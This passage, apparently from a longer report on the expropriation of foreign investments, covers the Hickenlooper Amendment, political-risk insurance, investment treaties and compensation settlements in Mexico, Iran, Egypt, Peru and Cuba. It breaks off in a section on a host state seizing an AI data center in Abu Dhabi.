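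Another problem was that the penalty bore no relation to the size of the loss. In the 1962 debate, Representative Thomas Morgan warned that a local ruler who wanted to bring down a friendly national government could seize an American business and make Washington cut off the country's aid. The telephone company Brizola seized was worth a few million dollars, and Brazil's aid was worth far more. Under a law on seized fishing boats, the United States could take the more proportionate step of subtracting the owner's claim from the host's aid. The House also passed a bill in 1971 that would have taken $20 from the price of each ton of a host's sugar and given the money to the owner. On Peru's normal exports this would have raised $9 million a year, so IPC's owner would have needed about 13 years to recover its $120 million.

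Many companies came to oppose the automatic penalty too. In 1973 the Council of the Americas, whose 200 members accounted for 90% of American direct investment in Latin America, asked Congress to repeal the amendment. Congress added the waiver instead. A company with several businesses in a country had to worry about what the host might do to those it had not seized. Companies also had other ways to protect themselves. *Standing Guard* (Lipson 1985) traces how their changing strategies affected American policy.

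In *The Empire Trap* (2013), the economic historian Noel Maurer finds that American sanctions or covert action got owners the market value of their property, or more, in almost every case. Lillich had found that the Hickenlooper Amendment made little or no difference to compensation in Argentina, Brazil, Ceylon and Indonesia. Both findings can be right, because Maurer covers a much longer period and many more kinds of pressure than one law. Maurer still objects to such pressure, because protecting investors drew Washington into disputes that increasingly harmed American strategic interests. An automatic penalty would make that worse, since any company that lost its property could set American policy toward the country concerned.

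The cases of Ceylon and Peru suggest that quiet pressure was the better way to get paid. Washington kept something to offer Peru while it kept talking, whereas suspending aid uses up the threat and leaves only the promise to restore it. Egypt had already lost the Aswan loan when it took the canal, so Washington could no longer threaten to withdraw it. But quiet pressure is poor at deterring other countries, because they can't see it. To another government in 1969, Peru would have looked like a country that had taken an American oil company and kept its aid. Congress evidently still saw a use for a public rule, and in 1994 it passed a further ban on aid to governments that had taken American property since 1956 (the U.S. Code's *Expropriation of United States property*).

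### Seizures that never happened

In 1971 a senator listed 14 countries that had expropriated property since the Hickenlooper Amendment passed. The list shows that the amendment did not stop every seizure, but it can't show how many it prevented. Suppose 20 governments consider taking an American company and the threat of losing aid stops 15 of them. The record will contain only the five seizures that the threat failed to stop, and someone who studied only those cases would wrongly conclude that it never works.

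Congress believed the amendment had prevented seizures in Honduras and Panama. Honduras is a plausible example, because its government softened a land reform law in 1962 after protests from the United Fruit Company and Washington. A company official later told McInnis that the amendment was a useful deterrent. But Honduras depended on the United States in many other ways and might have backed down without the amendment.

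The worldwide figures are also inconclusive. Kobrin's count of expropriations rose from the mid-1960s, when the penalty was supposed to be automatic, and peaked in the mid-1970s. It then fell, although by that time the president could waive the penalty. A strong deterrent should have produced roughly the opposite pattern. But oil prices and other causes of the rise and fall could easily have hidden a modest effect from the threat of losing aid.

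A better test would compare American companies with other foreign companies in the same country and industry. If a host that depended on American aid seized British firms but left American ones alone, that would be good evidence of deterrence. Ceylon took property from both, but it had little reason to spare the Americans because only about a million dollars of aid was at risk.

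## Political-risk insurance and investment treaties

After Peru seized IPC's oil fields, the company's owner waited more than five years for payment. Political-risk insurance covers an investor's losses from expropriation, political violence or blocked currency, so an insured owner can collect from the insurer without waiting for the host to pay. An investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, lets the owner take the host to arbitration without involving its own government.

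### How government insurance works

The United States began selling political-risk insurance in 1948 as part of the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe, and later moved the program to developing countries. The government's foreign aid agency ran it until January 1971, when the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC) took over. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) replaced OPIC at the end of 2019. The World Bank has had its own insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), since 1988.

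OPIC sold expropriation insurance only in countries that had signed an agreement with the United States. Under OPIC's model agreement, the host accepts that OPIC takes over an investor's rights and claims once it has paid the investor, which is known as subrogation. If the two governments can't settle a dispute within six months, either can take it to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. OPIC can claim no more than the investor could have, but the host faces a government that has paid out its own money, and the host has already agreed how to decide what it owes. Britain had no such agreement with Iran when it went to the International Court of Justice in 1951.

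The policy covered creeping expropriation as well as outright seizure. It excluded lawful regulation and taxation, and government actions the investor had provoked. According to OPIC's handbook from about 2007, it covered only a total loss in most cases, so an owner who lost half its profits to a new tax would probably have received nothing.

OPIC's *Premium Base Rates* lists what investors paid in 2009. Expropriation insurance for a factory cost 50 to 70 cents a year per $100 of cover. For oil companies it cost 35 to 50 cents while they were exploring but $1.35 to $1.60 once they were developing a field or pumping oil. The increase reflects Vernon's obsolescing bargain, since a host has little reason to seize an oil field before anyone has found oil. OPIC fixed the rate for the whole contract, which could last 20 years. It also couldn't cancel, so when a country became more dangerous, OPIC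 could only stop selling new policies there.

Governments sometimes reverse a seizure, so insurers wait before paying. OPIC paid only after a host government's interference with an oil project had lasted at least six months, or a default on an insured loan had lasted at least three. It paid companies the book value of their own investment, excluding the value of possible future profits. Owners had to bear at least 10% of the risk, but banks could insure an entire loan. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* carried the 10% rule over to the DFC.

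### From premium to recovery

Suppose an American company builds a factory abroad for $100 million and insures 90% of it at 60 cents per $100 of coverage. The premium is $540,000 a year, or $5.4 million over ten years. The host state then seizes the factory, which now has a book value of $80 million. The insurer pays 90% of that, or $72 million, and takes over the company's claim against the state. If the factory's future profits were worth $150 million, the company is still $78 million worse off.

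The host agrees to repay the insurer the $72 million in ten equal yearly installments without interest. The insurer can eventually report that it recovered 100% of its money. But at a discount rate of 10%, with the first installment due after a year, the installments are worth only $44 million on the day of the payout. In present value, the insurer has lost $28 million, or 39% of what it paid.

Recovering even part of each payout lets an insurer charge a much lower premium. If the insurer recovered nothing, a premium of 0.6% would cover its losses only while the chance of seizure stayed below 0.6% a year. If it loses 39% of each payout, the same premium covers its losses up to a chance of about 1.5% a year. A government that can persuade hosts to repay can therefore insure riskier countries than a private company charging the same premium.

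### Chile's copper mines

In 1967 Chile bought 51% of El Teniente, Kennecott's underground copper mine, and Kennecott lent the joint venture $80 million to expand it. Two years later Anaconda sold Chile 51% of its Chuquicamata and El Salvador mines and accepted bonds as payment. The companies could see that Chile might want the remaining 49%. In May 1969 the American embassy sent Washington a cable titled "Imminent Copper Nationalization?", and both companies bought expropriation insurance from the US government (Edwards 2025, *Expropriation Without Compensation*).

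Kennecott also sold long-term contracts for the mine's copper to customers in Europe and Asia, then sold the right to collect on those contracts to banks. A seizure would therefore upset customers and lenders on several continents.

Neither the insurance nor these contracts stopped Allende's government from nationalizing the large mines. Chile's congress unanimously approved a constitutional amendment to do so in July 1971. The government would pay book value less "excessive profits", which it defined as annual profits above 12% of book value since 1955. By this calculation Anaconda and Kennecott owed Chile about $400 million.

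This was dangerous for OPIC, which was only six months old. In March 1971 the US program had $3.8 billion of expropriation insurance in force, more of it in Chile than in any other country, according to Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner*. At the end of 1972 OPIC had a reserve of $126 million to meet all its claims. ITT alone was claiming $92.5 million for its Chilean telephone company, which Allende's government had also taken over. A 1973 audit, the Comptroller General of the United States' *Management Of Investment Insurance, Loan Guarantees, And Claim Payments*, warned that catastrophic losses would force OPIC to ask Congress for more money.

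OPIC paid Kennecott about $67 million for its insured loan in December 1972, some 17 months after the seizure. It rejected ITT's claim in April 1973, arguing that the company had broken the terms of its policy. By then a Senate inquiry had revealed that ITT had offered the CIA money to help keep Allende out of office. Arbitrators ruled for ITT in 1974, and the two sides then settled, according to a newspaper clipping in the CIA's *ITT Settles Chile Claims With OPIC*.

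Anaconda's claim took even longer. One question in *Anaconda Company and Another v. Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1975) was whether Chile had expropriated the money it still owed Anaconda for the shares bought in 1969. OPIC challenged the arbitrators' decision in court. The judge's memorandum, Flannery (1976), in *Overseas Private Inv. Corp. v. Anaconda Co*, is dated five years after the seizure.

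In 1974, while Anaconda was still in dispute with its insurer, Pinochet's government agreed to pay Anaconda $253 million and Kennecott $68 million for the mines Chile had taken. The government wanted trade and credit from the United States.

### Claims paid and recovered

OPIC and the DFC have recovered nearly all the money they have paid on claims. TXF's *OPIC* (2016), an article by an OPIC vice president, counts 298 claims from 1971 through the 2015 fiscal year. OPIC paid $977 million on them and recovered $1.006 billion, or 103%. The Center for Global Development's *From Debt Swaps to War Zones*, a think tank's account of the DFC's insurance, counts 311 claims by 2024, with $1.06 billion paid and $1.02 billion recovered, or 96%.

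The difference between the two counts suggests that insurers have recovered a smaller share of what they paid on recent claims. They paid roughly $80 million on the 13 claims added after 2015, while recoveries rose by only about $15 million. Hosts often take years to repay, so the gap may still close. Both counts include claims for political violence and blocked currency. They also add dollars from different decades, so a recovery rate near 100% can hide a loss in real terms, as in the factory example.

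MIGA has paid far fewer claims. It paid its first in 2000, giving the American company Enron $15 million after Indonesia suspended a power plant project in Java. Indonesia later repaid MIGA. Host governments have a strong reason to settle with MIGA, because most of them are its shareholders and many also borrow from the World Bank.

### Who paid for the aircraft in Russia

Private insurers usually can't rely on an agreement with the host state, so they limit their risk in other ways. Aviation war insurance, for example, often lets the insurer cancel with seven days' notice. It also distinguishes government seizure from ordinary loss, which determined who paid for the leased aircraft that Russia kept flying after 2022.

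The leasing companies' policies had two parts. The "war risks" part covered a list of war risks, and the "all risks" part covered any other cause of loss. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian airlines had kept the planes for business reasons, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government was responsible.

On 11 June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales decided six lawsuits over 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion. According to the court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the owners lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export. The war-risks insurers therefore had to pay under "contingent" cover, which broadly applies when an owner can't collect under the airline's insurance. The judge rejected the insurers' argument that Western sanctions prevented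 them from paying.

AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company, won more than $1 billion before interest for over 100 aircraft, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment in US$1bn Russian Aircraft insurance litigation* (2025). The law firm note published by Legal 500 puts the award at £809 million and calls it the largest UK courts have ever made. AerCap originally claimed about $3.5 billion under the all-risks part, which had a much higher limit. It therefore mattered greatly to both AerCap and the insurers whether the airlines or the government had taken the planes.

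The insurers have since tried to recover some of their money. Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis $240 million. Corry (2026) reports in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* that in May 2026 the High Court rejected their claims for about $340 million. The court told them to use subrogation, which means relying on AerCap's rights against others instead of claiming in their own right.

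The owners are also pursuing the London companies that reinsured the airlines' own policies. The law firm Stewarts says that those policies let an owner claim directly from the reinsurers, and that the court will apply Russian law. The reinsurers argue that Russian law does not allow such claims, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

Some money has come from Russia itself. In 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap about $645 million for 17 aircraft leased to Aeroflot, and the payment gave Aeroflot clear title to the planes. For more than a year Russia had kept the jets without paying, but clear title was still valuable to Aeroflot because it might one day want to fly them abroad.

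### How a treaty claim works

An investment treaty usually bars the host from expropriating without compensation and from treating foreign investors unfairly. It also contains the host's advance consent to arbitration with any investor from the other country, which an owner accepts by filing a claim. Douglas explains in *Investment Claims* that the claim belongs to the investor and that the investor's home state has no legal interest in it. The owner therefore doesn't need its government to take up the case, which helps when that government has other priorities, as the US government did in Peru.

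Many claims go to the World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID. Normally each side appoints one arbitrator and a third presides. The losing side can't appeal, but it can ask a committee to annul the award on a few narrow grounds. Other ICSID members must treat the award like a final judgment of their own courts. Payment is still not guaranteed, because most countries protect embassies, central bank reserves and other state property from creditors.

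A dispute between Occidental Petroleum and Ecuador shows how long the process can take. In May 2006 Ecuador cancelled Occidental's contract for Block 15, a large oil field in the Amazon, and its state company took over the wells. Ecuador accused Occidental of transferring a 40% interest in the field to another company without permission. Occidental filed a claim within days under the treaty between the United States and Ecuador.

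The tribunal took more than six years to rule. In October 2012 it found that cancelling the contract was out of proportion to the offense. It valued the field at about $2.36 billion, subtracted a quarter because Occidental was partly at fault, and awarded $1.77 billion plus interest. Ecuador applied for an annulment, and in November 2015 an annulment committee cut the award by 40%, to $1.06 billion, because that share of the investment belonged to the other company. Early in 2016 Ecuador agreed to pay about $980 million, and it paid that year.

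Occidental's own 60% of the field was worth about $1.42 billion by the tribunal's valuation, so the $980 million it received covered 69% of its loss. At a discount rate of 10%, though, $980 million paid after ten years is worth only $378 million at the start, or 27% of the loss. Occidental still fared better than ConocoPhillips, which has collected only a fraction of its 2019 award against Venezuela.

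### Prevention or payment?

Insurance can make owners less careful, because they no longer bear most of the loss. Edwards gives a formula that helps show how strong the effect could be. A company choosing between a safe country and a risky one should ask for

required return = (safe return + expected loss) ÷ (1 − expected loss)

The expected loss is the yearly chance of seizure multiplied by the share of the investment the owner would not get back. If the safe return is 11.6%, the chance of seizure is 10% and the owner would lose half the investment, the expected loss is 5% and the required return is 17.5%. (Edwards gives 22% for the same figures, apparently an arithmetical error.) If insurance reduces the owner's loss to a tenth of the investment, the required return falls to 12.7% plus the premium, and the company will accept projects it would otherwise have rejected.

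This is partly intended, since the program exists to encourage investment in poor countries. But in 1971 Resources raised the worry that an insured company will also take less trouble to stay on good terms with the host, and ITT's behavior in Chile made that worry look reasonable. The 10% that owners must bear and the exclusion for provoked seizures are meant to limit the problem. Paying book value gives the owner of a profitable business a further reason to avoid seizure, but it can give the owner of a failing one a reason to want it. If the factory in the earlier example were worth only $50 million, its owner would gain $22 million from a seizure.

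OPIC's officials argued that insurance also prevented seizures. When an insured project ran into trouble, OPIC and the local embassy talked to the host government before the owner had a claim. This probably helped in some cases, but the low number of claims doesn't prove it. OPIC insured only projects that the host government had approved, and usually only those that the embassy or the aid mission recommended, so they were safer than average from the start.

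Research on treaties has mostly measured their effect on investment rather than on seizures, and the results conflict. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess found in 2005 that developing countries that signed more treaties attracted more foreign investment. The same year, Jennifer Tobin and Susan Rose-Ackerman found little effect in countries that investors considered risky. Even a clear increase in investment would not show that treaties prevent seizures, because investors might expect compensation afterwards. Venezuela had a treaty with the Netherlands but still took the projects that ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips held through Dutch companies.

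In the earlier inequality, insurance and treaties raise P, the cost of penalties, only if the host expects to pay. A leader who will be out of office before the award arrives can largely ignore it. A host that needs loans or trade from the owner's home state can't ignore it, which may explain why OPIC recovered so much of its money. There is stronger evidence that insurance and treaties compensate owners than that they prevent seizures.

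### How much cover an owner can buy

The DFC can insure up to $1 billion of an investor's losses, usually for 3 to 20 years. That limit is high for a factory but slightly below what AerCap won for its aircraft. The DFC can draw on its reserves, which stood at $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2025, and borrow from the Treasury if they run out.

The DFC is less useful against a hostile state. In March 2026 President Trump told it to insure ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and it promised up to $20 billion of reinsurance. American reinsurers added $20 billion in April. Analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated that the 329 ships in the Persian Gulf could need $352 billion of cover. The Center for Global Development pointed out that the United States would have no way to make Iran repay it through subrogation, so American taxpayers would bear the losses. In Ukraine, where most private insurers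 had stopped selling cover, the DFC and MIGA agreed in June to set up a framework for political-risk insurance, according to Claims Journal's *US DFC And World Bank's MIGA Setting Up Political Risk Insurance* (2026).

A law of 18 December 2025 raised the limit on the DFC's total outstanding commitments, including loans, equity and insurance, from $60 billion to $205 billion. The agency had used just over $42 billion by the end of that month, so it is unlikely to reach the new limit soon. The law's date comes from Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration signs into law the FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

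The limits are tighter in rich countries. The Center for Global Development's *DFC Reauthorization* explains that the DFC can have at most $20.5 billion at risk in high-income countries and can support no more than 25% of a project's cost there. It must first give private investors and insurers a chance to support the project on workable terms. Most of the 20 richest countries are off limits except for projects in energy, critical minerals, or information and communications technology.

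## Compensation settlements

An owner has to recover any uninsured loss from the host state. Mexico, Iran, Egypt and Peru all eventually paid something, but Cuba has paid American owners nothing in more than 65 years.

### What a seized plant is worth

Suppose a company built a plant ten years ago for $200 million and writes $10 million off its value every year. The plant has always earned $30 million a year after tax. Its concession has ten years left, after which the host will receive the plant for nothing. If the host seizes the plant now, its book value is $100 million.

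Going-concern value is what the plant's future profits are worth today. At a discount rate of 10%, profits of $30 million a year for ten years are worth $184 million. An expert hired by the host might argue that the business is risky and use 20%, which gives $126 million. If the concession had only three years left, then even at 10% the profits would be worth $75 million, less than the book value.

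The host may then subtract what it says the owner owes. A claim for $20 million in back taxes reduces the $100 million book value to $80 million. A claim for "excess profits" can eliminate it entirely. Chile's 1971 rule allowed a yearly profit of 12% of book value. Under that rule, the plant would have been allowed $186 million over the ten years, but it earned $300 million. Subtracting the extra $114 million from the book value leaves the owner owing the host $14 million, before any back taxes.

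Book value is easy to check, but it ignores inflation and how well the business has done. It can also work against an owner that has written its plant down quickly, by leaving a low book value. Richard Stokes, the British minister who led the failed talks in Tehran in 1951, looked at AIOC's accounts afterwards and was startled by how much the company had already written off. He told Attlee that the Iranians "are being asked to pay twice", according to *Divvying Up the Loot* (Norouzi and Norouzi, 2019), a history sympathetic to Mosaddeq.

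Compensation at going-concern value pays the owner for profits it has not yet earned, some of which come from the host's own oil or location. If the company is listed, its share price gives a quick estimate of this value. But investors sell when they expect a seizure, so a government could lower the compensation it owes by threatening to take the asset.

Tribunals now tend to base compensation on market value, which can produce very large awards, such as the one ConocoPhillips won against Venezuela. That case took 12 years, according to Compass Lexecon, the consultancy that valued the projects for the company. Most of the award is still unpaid. The older settlements were much smaller, but the host states generally paid them.

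### Mexico: two engineers and a loan

Mexico settled with the American oil companies first, but not as a group. In 1940 Sinclair Oil accepted $8 million and the right to buy 20 million barrels at 25 cents below the market price, a discount worth another $5 million. The others held out for far more. Washington backed them until war began in Europe, then pressed them to settle, according to the US State Department.

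Each government appointed an engineer, Morris Cooke for the United States and Manuel Zevada for Mexico. In April 1942 they valued the remaining companies' property at $23,995,991, including $18.4 million for Standard Oil of New Jersey. Mexico paid $9 million immediately and the rest in yearly installments. With interest, the total came to $29,137,700.84, and the last payment was due in September 1947, according to Time's *Oil Soap for Harry*.

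*The Empire Struck Back*, a study of the Mexican case, calculates that Standard Oil had paid about $19.2 million for its Mexican business, in 1938 dollars, and got back $19.4 million after allowing for interest and inflation. By this measure, the company lost nothing. The press, however, thought the oil companies had lost badly, and Time's *OIL* declared Mexico the winner "hands down".

That is probably a little generous. The yearly payments listed in the study come to about $19 million for Standard Oil at the study's 3.2% interest rate, but this ignores inflation, and American prices rose by more than half between 1938 and 1947. Standard Oil had also bought most of the business in 1932, when the Depression had made oil companies cheap. On the other hand, its fields were declining, and the Mexican subsidiary had paid no dividends since 1932. The company seems to have recovered most of the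 property's value, though much less than it had demanded.

Mexican Eagle, the British-run company, waited longer for a settlement and got a better one. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom and the Government* (1946), each side named an expert to value the property as it stood when Mexico took it. The experts were to ignore technical considerations and proceed "on a basis of justice and equity". Mexico would pay in US dollars, with interest.

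The two sides settled on $81.5 million in 1947. The historian Lorenzo Meyer, quoted in *The Empire Struck Back*, regarded this as a Mexican victory because it was only a third of the property's full value, which implies a value of about $245 million. That value included the oil deposits that the company claimed as its own, although Mexico's 1917 constitution gave the nation ownership of oil in the ground.

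The price looks high if the deposits are not counted. In 1936 Mexican Eagle's shares were worth a total of $12.2 million, and the book value of its assets was $16.5 million. Mexico paid $132.8 million, including interest, between 1948 and 1962. *The Empire Struck Back* values these payments at $43.6 million in 1938 terms, more than three times what the shares had been worth. The 1936 share price may understate the company's value, because the company did not reach final terms for the government's part of the rich Poza Rica field until 1937, but it is still hard to argue that Mexico underpaid.

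Mexico's compensation to Mexican Eagle paid for access to American credit as well as for oil fields. In 1946 Mexico was negotiating $150 million in American credit. Britain asked Washington to hold back new loans until Mexico settled with the company, and Washington tacitly agreed.

### Iran: a payment from each side of the table

In March 1954, seven months after the coup that removed Mosaddeq, AIOC's chairman, Sir William Fraser, opened by demanding $1.267 billion from the other oil companies for a 60% share in the new consortium. He also wanted 110 million tons of free oil from Iran, worth about $1.46 billion, as compensation for AIOC's lost future profits. The companies thought Iran's whole oil industry was worth no more than $800 million. Many of the Americans involved saw no reason for Iran to pay for lost profits when AIOC was about to sell most of its rights.

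Iran counterclaimed more than £300 million ($840 million) for back taxes and royalties, a share of AIOC's reserves and dividends, and damage done by the boycott. Loy Henderson, the American ambassador in Tehran, suggested that the two sides' claims should cancel out, and they very nearly did. By July Britain was trying to get £30 million, which the American ambassador in London, Aldrich (1954), described as a "much smaller sum than originally contemplated".

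Iran agreed to pay the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC) £25 million ($70 million). It would pay in ten equal yearly installments starting on 1 January 1957, according to the company's *Agreement Reached with AIOC* (1954). The settlement also released AIOC from every claim that Iran and the National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC) had against it, according to a memorandum that Henderson (1954) cabled to Washington. The British ambassador negotiated the compensation directly with Iran, while Herbert Hoover Jr. brokered the larger consortium deal for the United States.

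Of the £25 million, £15 million was for AIOC's losses since 1951. The other £10 million was for the fuel distribution business inside Iran, a small refinery and a small oil field. Fuad Rouhani, an Iranian adviser in the talks, put the real cost to Iran at £147 million or more, mainly by adding claims that Iran had given up. One was a claim for £51 million under the Supplemental Agreement of 1949, which is doubtful because the Majlis never ratified the agreement.

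AIOC got much more from the other companies. It was to receive £214 million, about $600 million, for their 60% share, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1954). The companies would pay $90 million in cash and the remaining $510 million at 10 cents a barrel. Norouzi and Norouzi take this to mean that AIOC bought 5.1 billion barrels of Iranian oil for 10 cents each, and they call it perhaps the world's greatest oil robbery. More likely, the companies paid AIOC a fee of 10 cents on each barrel they exported. That much oil would have been worth more than $10 billion, and the companies are unlikely to have given it to AIOC when they valued the entire industry at $800 million.

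### A reversal or a sale?

AIOC had in effect sold 60% of its business at a good price and kept the other 40%. The other companies would pay for the share "which they are acquiring", as a minister put it in July (Hansard, 1954). Their price of $600 million valued the whole industry at $1 billion, a quarter more than their own estimate.

Iran's position was much closer to the one it had tried to escape in 1951. The consortium would run the southern oil fields and the Abadan refinery for 25 years and could extend that to 40, which would take it to 1994, a few months after AIOC's old concession was due to run out. When the Iranians asked how much oil they could sell on their own, they were told "As much as you can pour in your hat". The companies would also decide how much oil to produce.

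Iran's chief negotiator, Amini, told the public in *An Unprecedented Event* (1954) that the agreement was "within the framework of the Nationalization Law". This was formally true, since Iran still owned the oil and the installations. In private, the foreign minister admitted that his government wanted only "decent window dressing".

Iran also got roughly half of the profits, a far better share than in the 1940s. But AIOC had already been willing to discuss an equal split in early 1951, and Iran had since lost more than three years of oil income. The 1954 agreement was therefore a reversal for Iran in nearly everything except legal ownership, even though AIOC experienced it as a forced sale.

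### Suez: compensation through the World Bank

The Suez Canal Company and Egypt settled faster than the parties in Mexico or Iran, with the World Bank mediating. They signed the main terms in Rome on 29 April 1958 in the presence of one of the bank's vice presidents, and completed the final agreement that July. Hansard's *Suez Canal Compensation Agreement* reproduces the April text.

Egypt promised 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, worth about $81 million at the fixed exchange rate. The company kept 5.3 million of this from tolls that shipowners had paid it in London and Paris since the seizure. Egypt would pay the other 23 million in six yearly installments without interest. The last was due on 1 January 1964, though Egypt could pay some of this sooner if Britain released Egypt's frozen sterling. The World Bank collected the installments and passed them on, so neither side had to rely on the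 other's bankers.

The company also kept everything it owned outside Egypt, and it remained responsible for its debts there and for the pensions of most former employees who had left. Letting it keep the foreign assets was a large concession, because Nasser's 1956 decree had required the company to surrender all its property, including what it held abroad, before shareholders received the last price of their shares on the Paris stock exchange. The British government thought the 1958 terms were better than the decree's, mainly because of the foreign assets (Hansard, 1958). The company used these assets to continue as an investment business.

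When a member of the House of Lords asked how the 28.3 million settlement compared with the value of what Egypt had taken, the minister, Viscount Hailsham, replied that the sum came from negotiation, "which seldom means an exact valuation".

### Peru: one payment, two explanations

In February 1974 Peru and the United States signed a lump-sum settlement, a single agreed payment that ends all claims from one or more seizures. The American Society of International Law published the text as *Peru-United States* (1974). James Greene, a New York banker sent as President Nixon's envoy, negotiated the settlement. Peru paid the US government about $76 million to divide among American owners, and paid about the same amount directly to some companies.

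The lump sum sidestepped the dispute over the International Petroleum Company (IPC). Peru paid the US government rather than the company, so it could keep insisting that IPC owed it money. Washington then gave IPC's parent more than $20 million of the sum, less than a fifth of what IPC had said its property was worth.

### Cuba: certified but unpaid

Americans who lost property in Cuba have an official valuation but no settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*, owners filed 8,821 claims with the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, the government body that assesses such losses. The commission certified 5,913 of them, worth $1,902,202,284.95. It finished nearly all of them by July 1972, while the evidence was still fresh, and added two more in 2006. Certification was meant to give American negotiators a figure, and it does not bring payment because the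 law stopped Congress from providing money for the claims.

Thirty companies hold about 57% of the value of the Cuba claims, and the commission allowed interest of 6% a year, according to the U.S.-Cuba Trade and Economic Council. The Real Deal's *Decades old Cuba property claims loom* (2026) puts the total with interest at roughly $9 billion. That figure must use simple interest, which is charged only on the original sum. Compound interest at the same rate since 1960 would bring the total to almost $90 billion.

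In June 2026 Cuba's deputy minister of foreign trade, Carlos Méndez, said the government was ready to seek an agreement covering both nationalized foreign companies and Cubans who had emigrated. *Cuba Signals Willingness to Negotiate Confiscated Properties with Exiled Nationals* (Morales, 2026) calls this the clearest such signal so far. Cuba could hardly pay even the original $1.9 billion in cash, so any deal would probably involve a large discount or payment in another form, such as investment rights.

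### The settlements compared

The last column of the table shows each set of payments discounted to the date of seizure at 5% a year, without adjusting for inflation.

| Amounts in millions of dollars | Owner's claim | Agreed sum | Years to agreement | Last payment due | Worth at seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico: American companies except Sinclair | – | 24 | 4 | 1947 | 22 |
| Mexico: Mexican Eagle | about 245 | 81.5 | 9 | 1962 | 59 |
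| Iran: paid by the government | 1,463 | 70 | 3 | 1966 | 43 |
| Iran: paid by other oil companies | 1,267 | 600 | 3 | depended on exports | – |
| Egypt: canal company | – | 81 | 2 | 1964 | 68 |
| Peru: paid to the US government | 120 (IPC only) | 76 | 5 | 1974 | – |
| Cuba: certified American claims | 1,902 | none | – | – | 0 |

Late payment without interest substantially reduced the value of compensation. Iran's £25 million, discounted to the day AIOC lost its property, was worth only about £15 million. Mexican Eagle waited longest, but Mexico paid it interest.

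### Why they settled

The hosts settled mainly to get something that the owner's government or its allies controlled. After the 1938 seizure, the US Treasury suspended its purchases of Mexican silver, which had supplied 24% of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936. Once relations improved, the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, financed a new refinery for Mexico in 1943. Zahedi's government in Iran needed oil revenue to survive, and only the big companies could sell enough Iranian oil to provide it.

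Egypt wanted Britain to release the frozen Egyptian accounts, which British ministers had openly described as security for British claims. On 28 February 1959, again with the World Bank's help, the two governments signed a wider agreement. Egypt would return the British property it still held and pay £27.5 million for what it had nationalized or compulsorily acquired (Hansard, 1959). Britain would unfreeze the accounts, according to JTA's *British Jews to Seek Compensation for Property Left in Egypt*. That December, the World Bank lent Egypt $56.5 million to improve the canal.

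The owners wanted cash, and a smaller sum soon could be worth more than a large claim that might never be paid. Sinclair's separate deal also showed that if a company held out alongside its rivals, one of them might settle and be paid first.

Precedent also mattered in these settlements. Hoover promised AIOC in October 1953 that Iran would not get better terms than other oil producers, and the companies agreed that December to hold to this. Britain had faced a similar problem over Mexico. Its boycott had increased sales of Venezuelan oil, and officials feared that a compromise with Mexico would anger Venezuela. The 1946 agreement therefore barred both governments from citing it as a precedent in any later dispute.

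Cuba and the United States have had less to offer each other. Under the American embargo, Cuba could not expect compensating American owners to bring it loans or customers. Between 1967 and 1986 it did reach lump-sum settlements with France, Switzerland, Britain, Canada, Spain and other countries whose companies it had seized. It had a reason to pay these countries because they were willing to do business with it.

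### Did cheap settlements encourage more seizures?

Egypt got the canal cheaply. If the canal's profits were around 17 million Egyptian pounds a year, the 23 million of new money that Egypt had to find was less than 17 months' profit, and it bought 12 extra years of ownership. These figures exclude the war and the five-month closure of the canal, which cost Egypt a lot more.

Low compensation alone does not appear to have tempted other governments to seize assets. Egypt settled in 1958, but Kobrin's worldwide count of seizures did not start rising until the mid-1960s. Cuba's seizures began in 1959, but Castro had political reasons of his own and never intended to settle on Egypt's terms. Mexico's earlier settlement with the American companies had a reputation for being cheap, but it had not persuaded Iranian officials to recommend copying Mexico.

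Peru offers some support for the idea that cheap settlements encourage seizures. It took over the American-owned Marcona iron mine in July 1975, only 17 months after signing the lump-sum agreement. But Velasco had been seizing foreign companies since 1968, long before he knew how much compensation he would have to pay. In the 1970s, when seizures peaked, many oil-producing countries also paid little more than book value. High oil prices and eager buyers probably explain both the seizures and the low payments, because they gave hosts a reason to seize and left owners in a weak position to bargain.

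Compensation is often too small a part of the total penalty to determine whether a government seizes an asset. Iran's installments came to £2.5 million a year, while the boycott had cost its government about £50 million a year. Doubling the compensation would have done little to deter another government from nationalizing its oil if it was sure of finding buyers.

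## What a host state would gain by seizing an AI data center

Iran and Egypt each took over an asset that could keep earning money for decades. But most of the cost of an AI data center is chips, and newer chips outperform them within a few years. A host state that seized a data center would have to profit from it quickly, using whichever parts it could hold and keep working.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

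One of the biggest AI projects outside the United States is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. and UAE governments announced it in May 2025, during President Trump's visit, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and brother of its president, controls G42.

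The first phase, Stargate UAE, has a $30 billion budget. G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the government will probably spread the later phases across different sites, all within the UAE, to make them harder to bomb.

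Just Security's 2025 analysis *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that the UAE may import 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies running data centers on the campus would get the rest. The full campus could hold up to 2.5 million chips.

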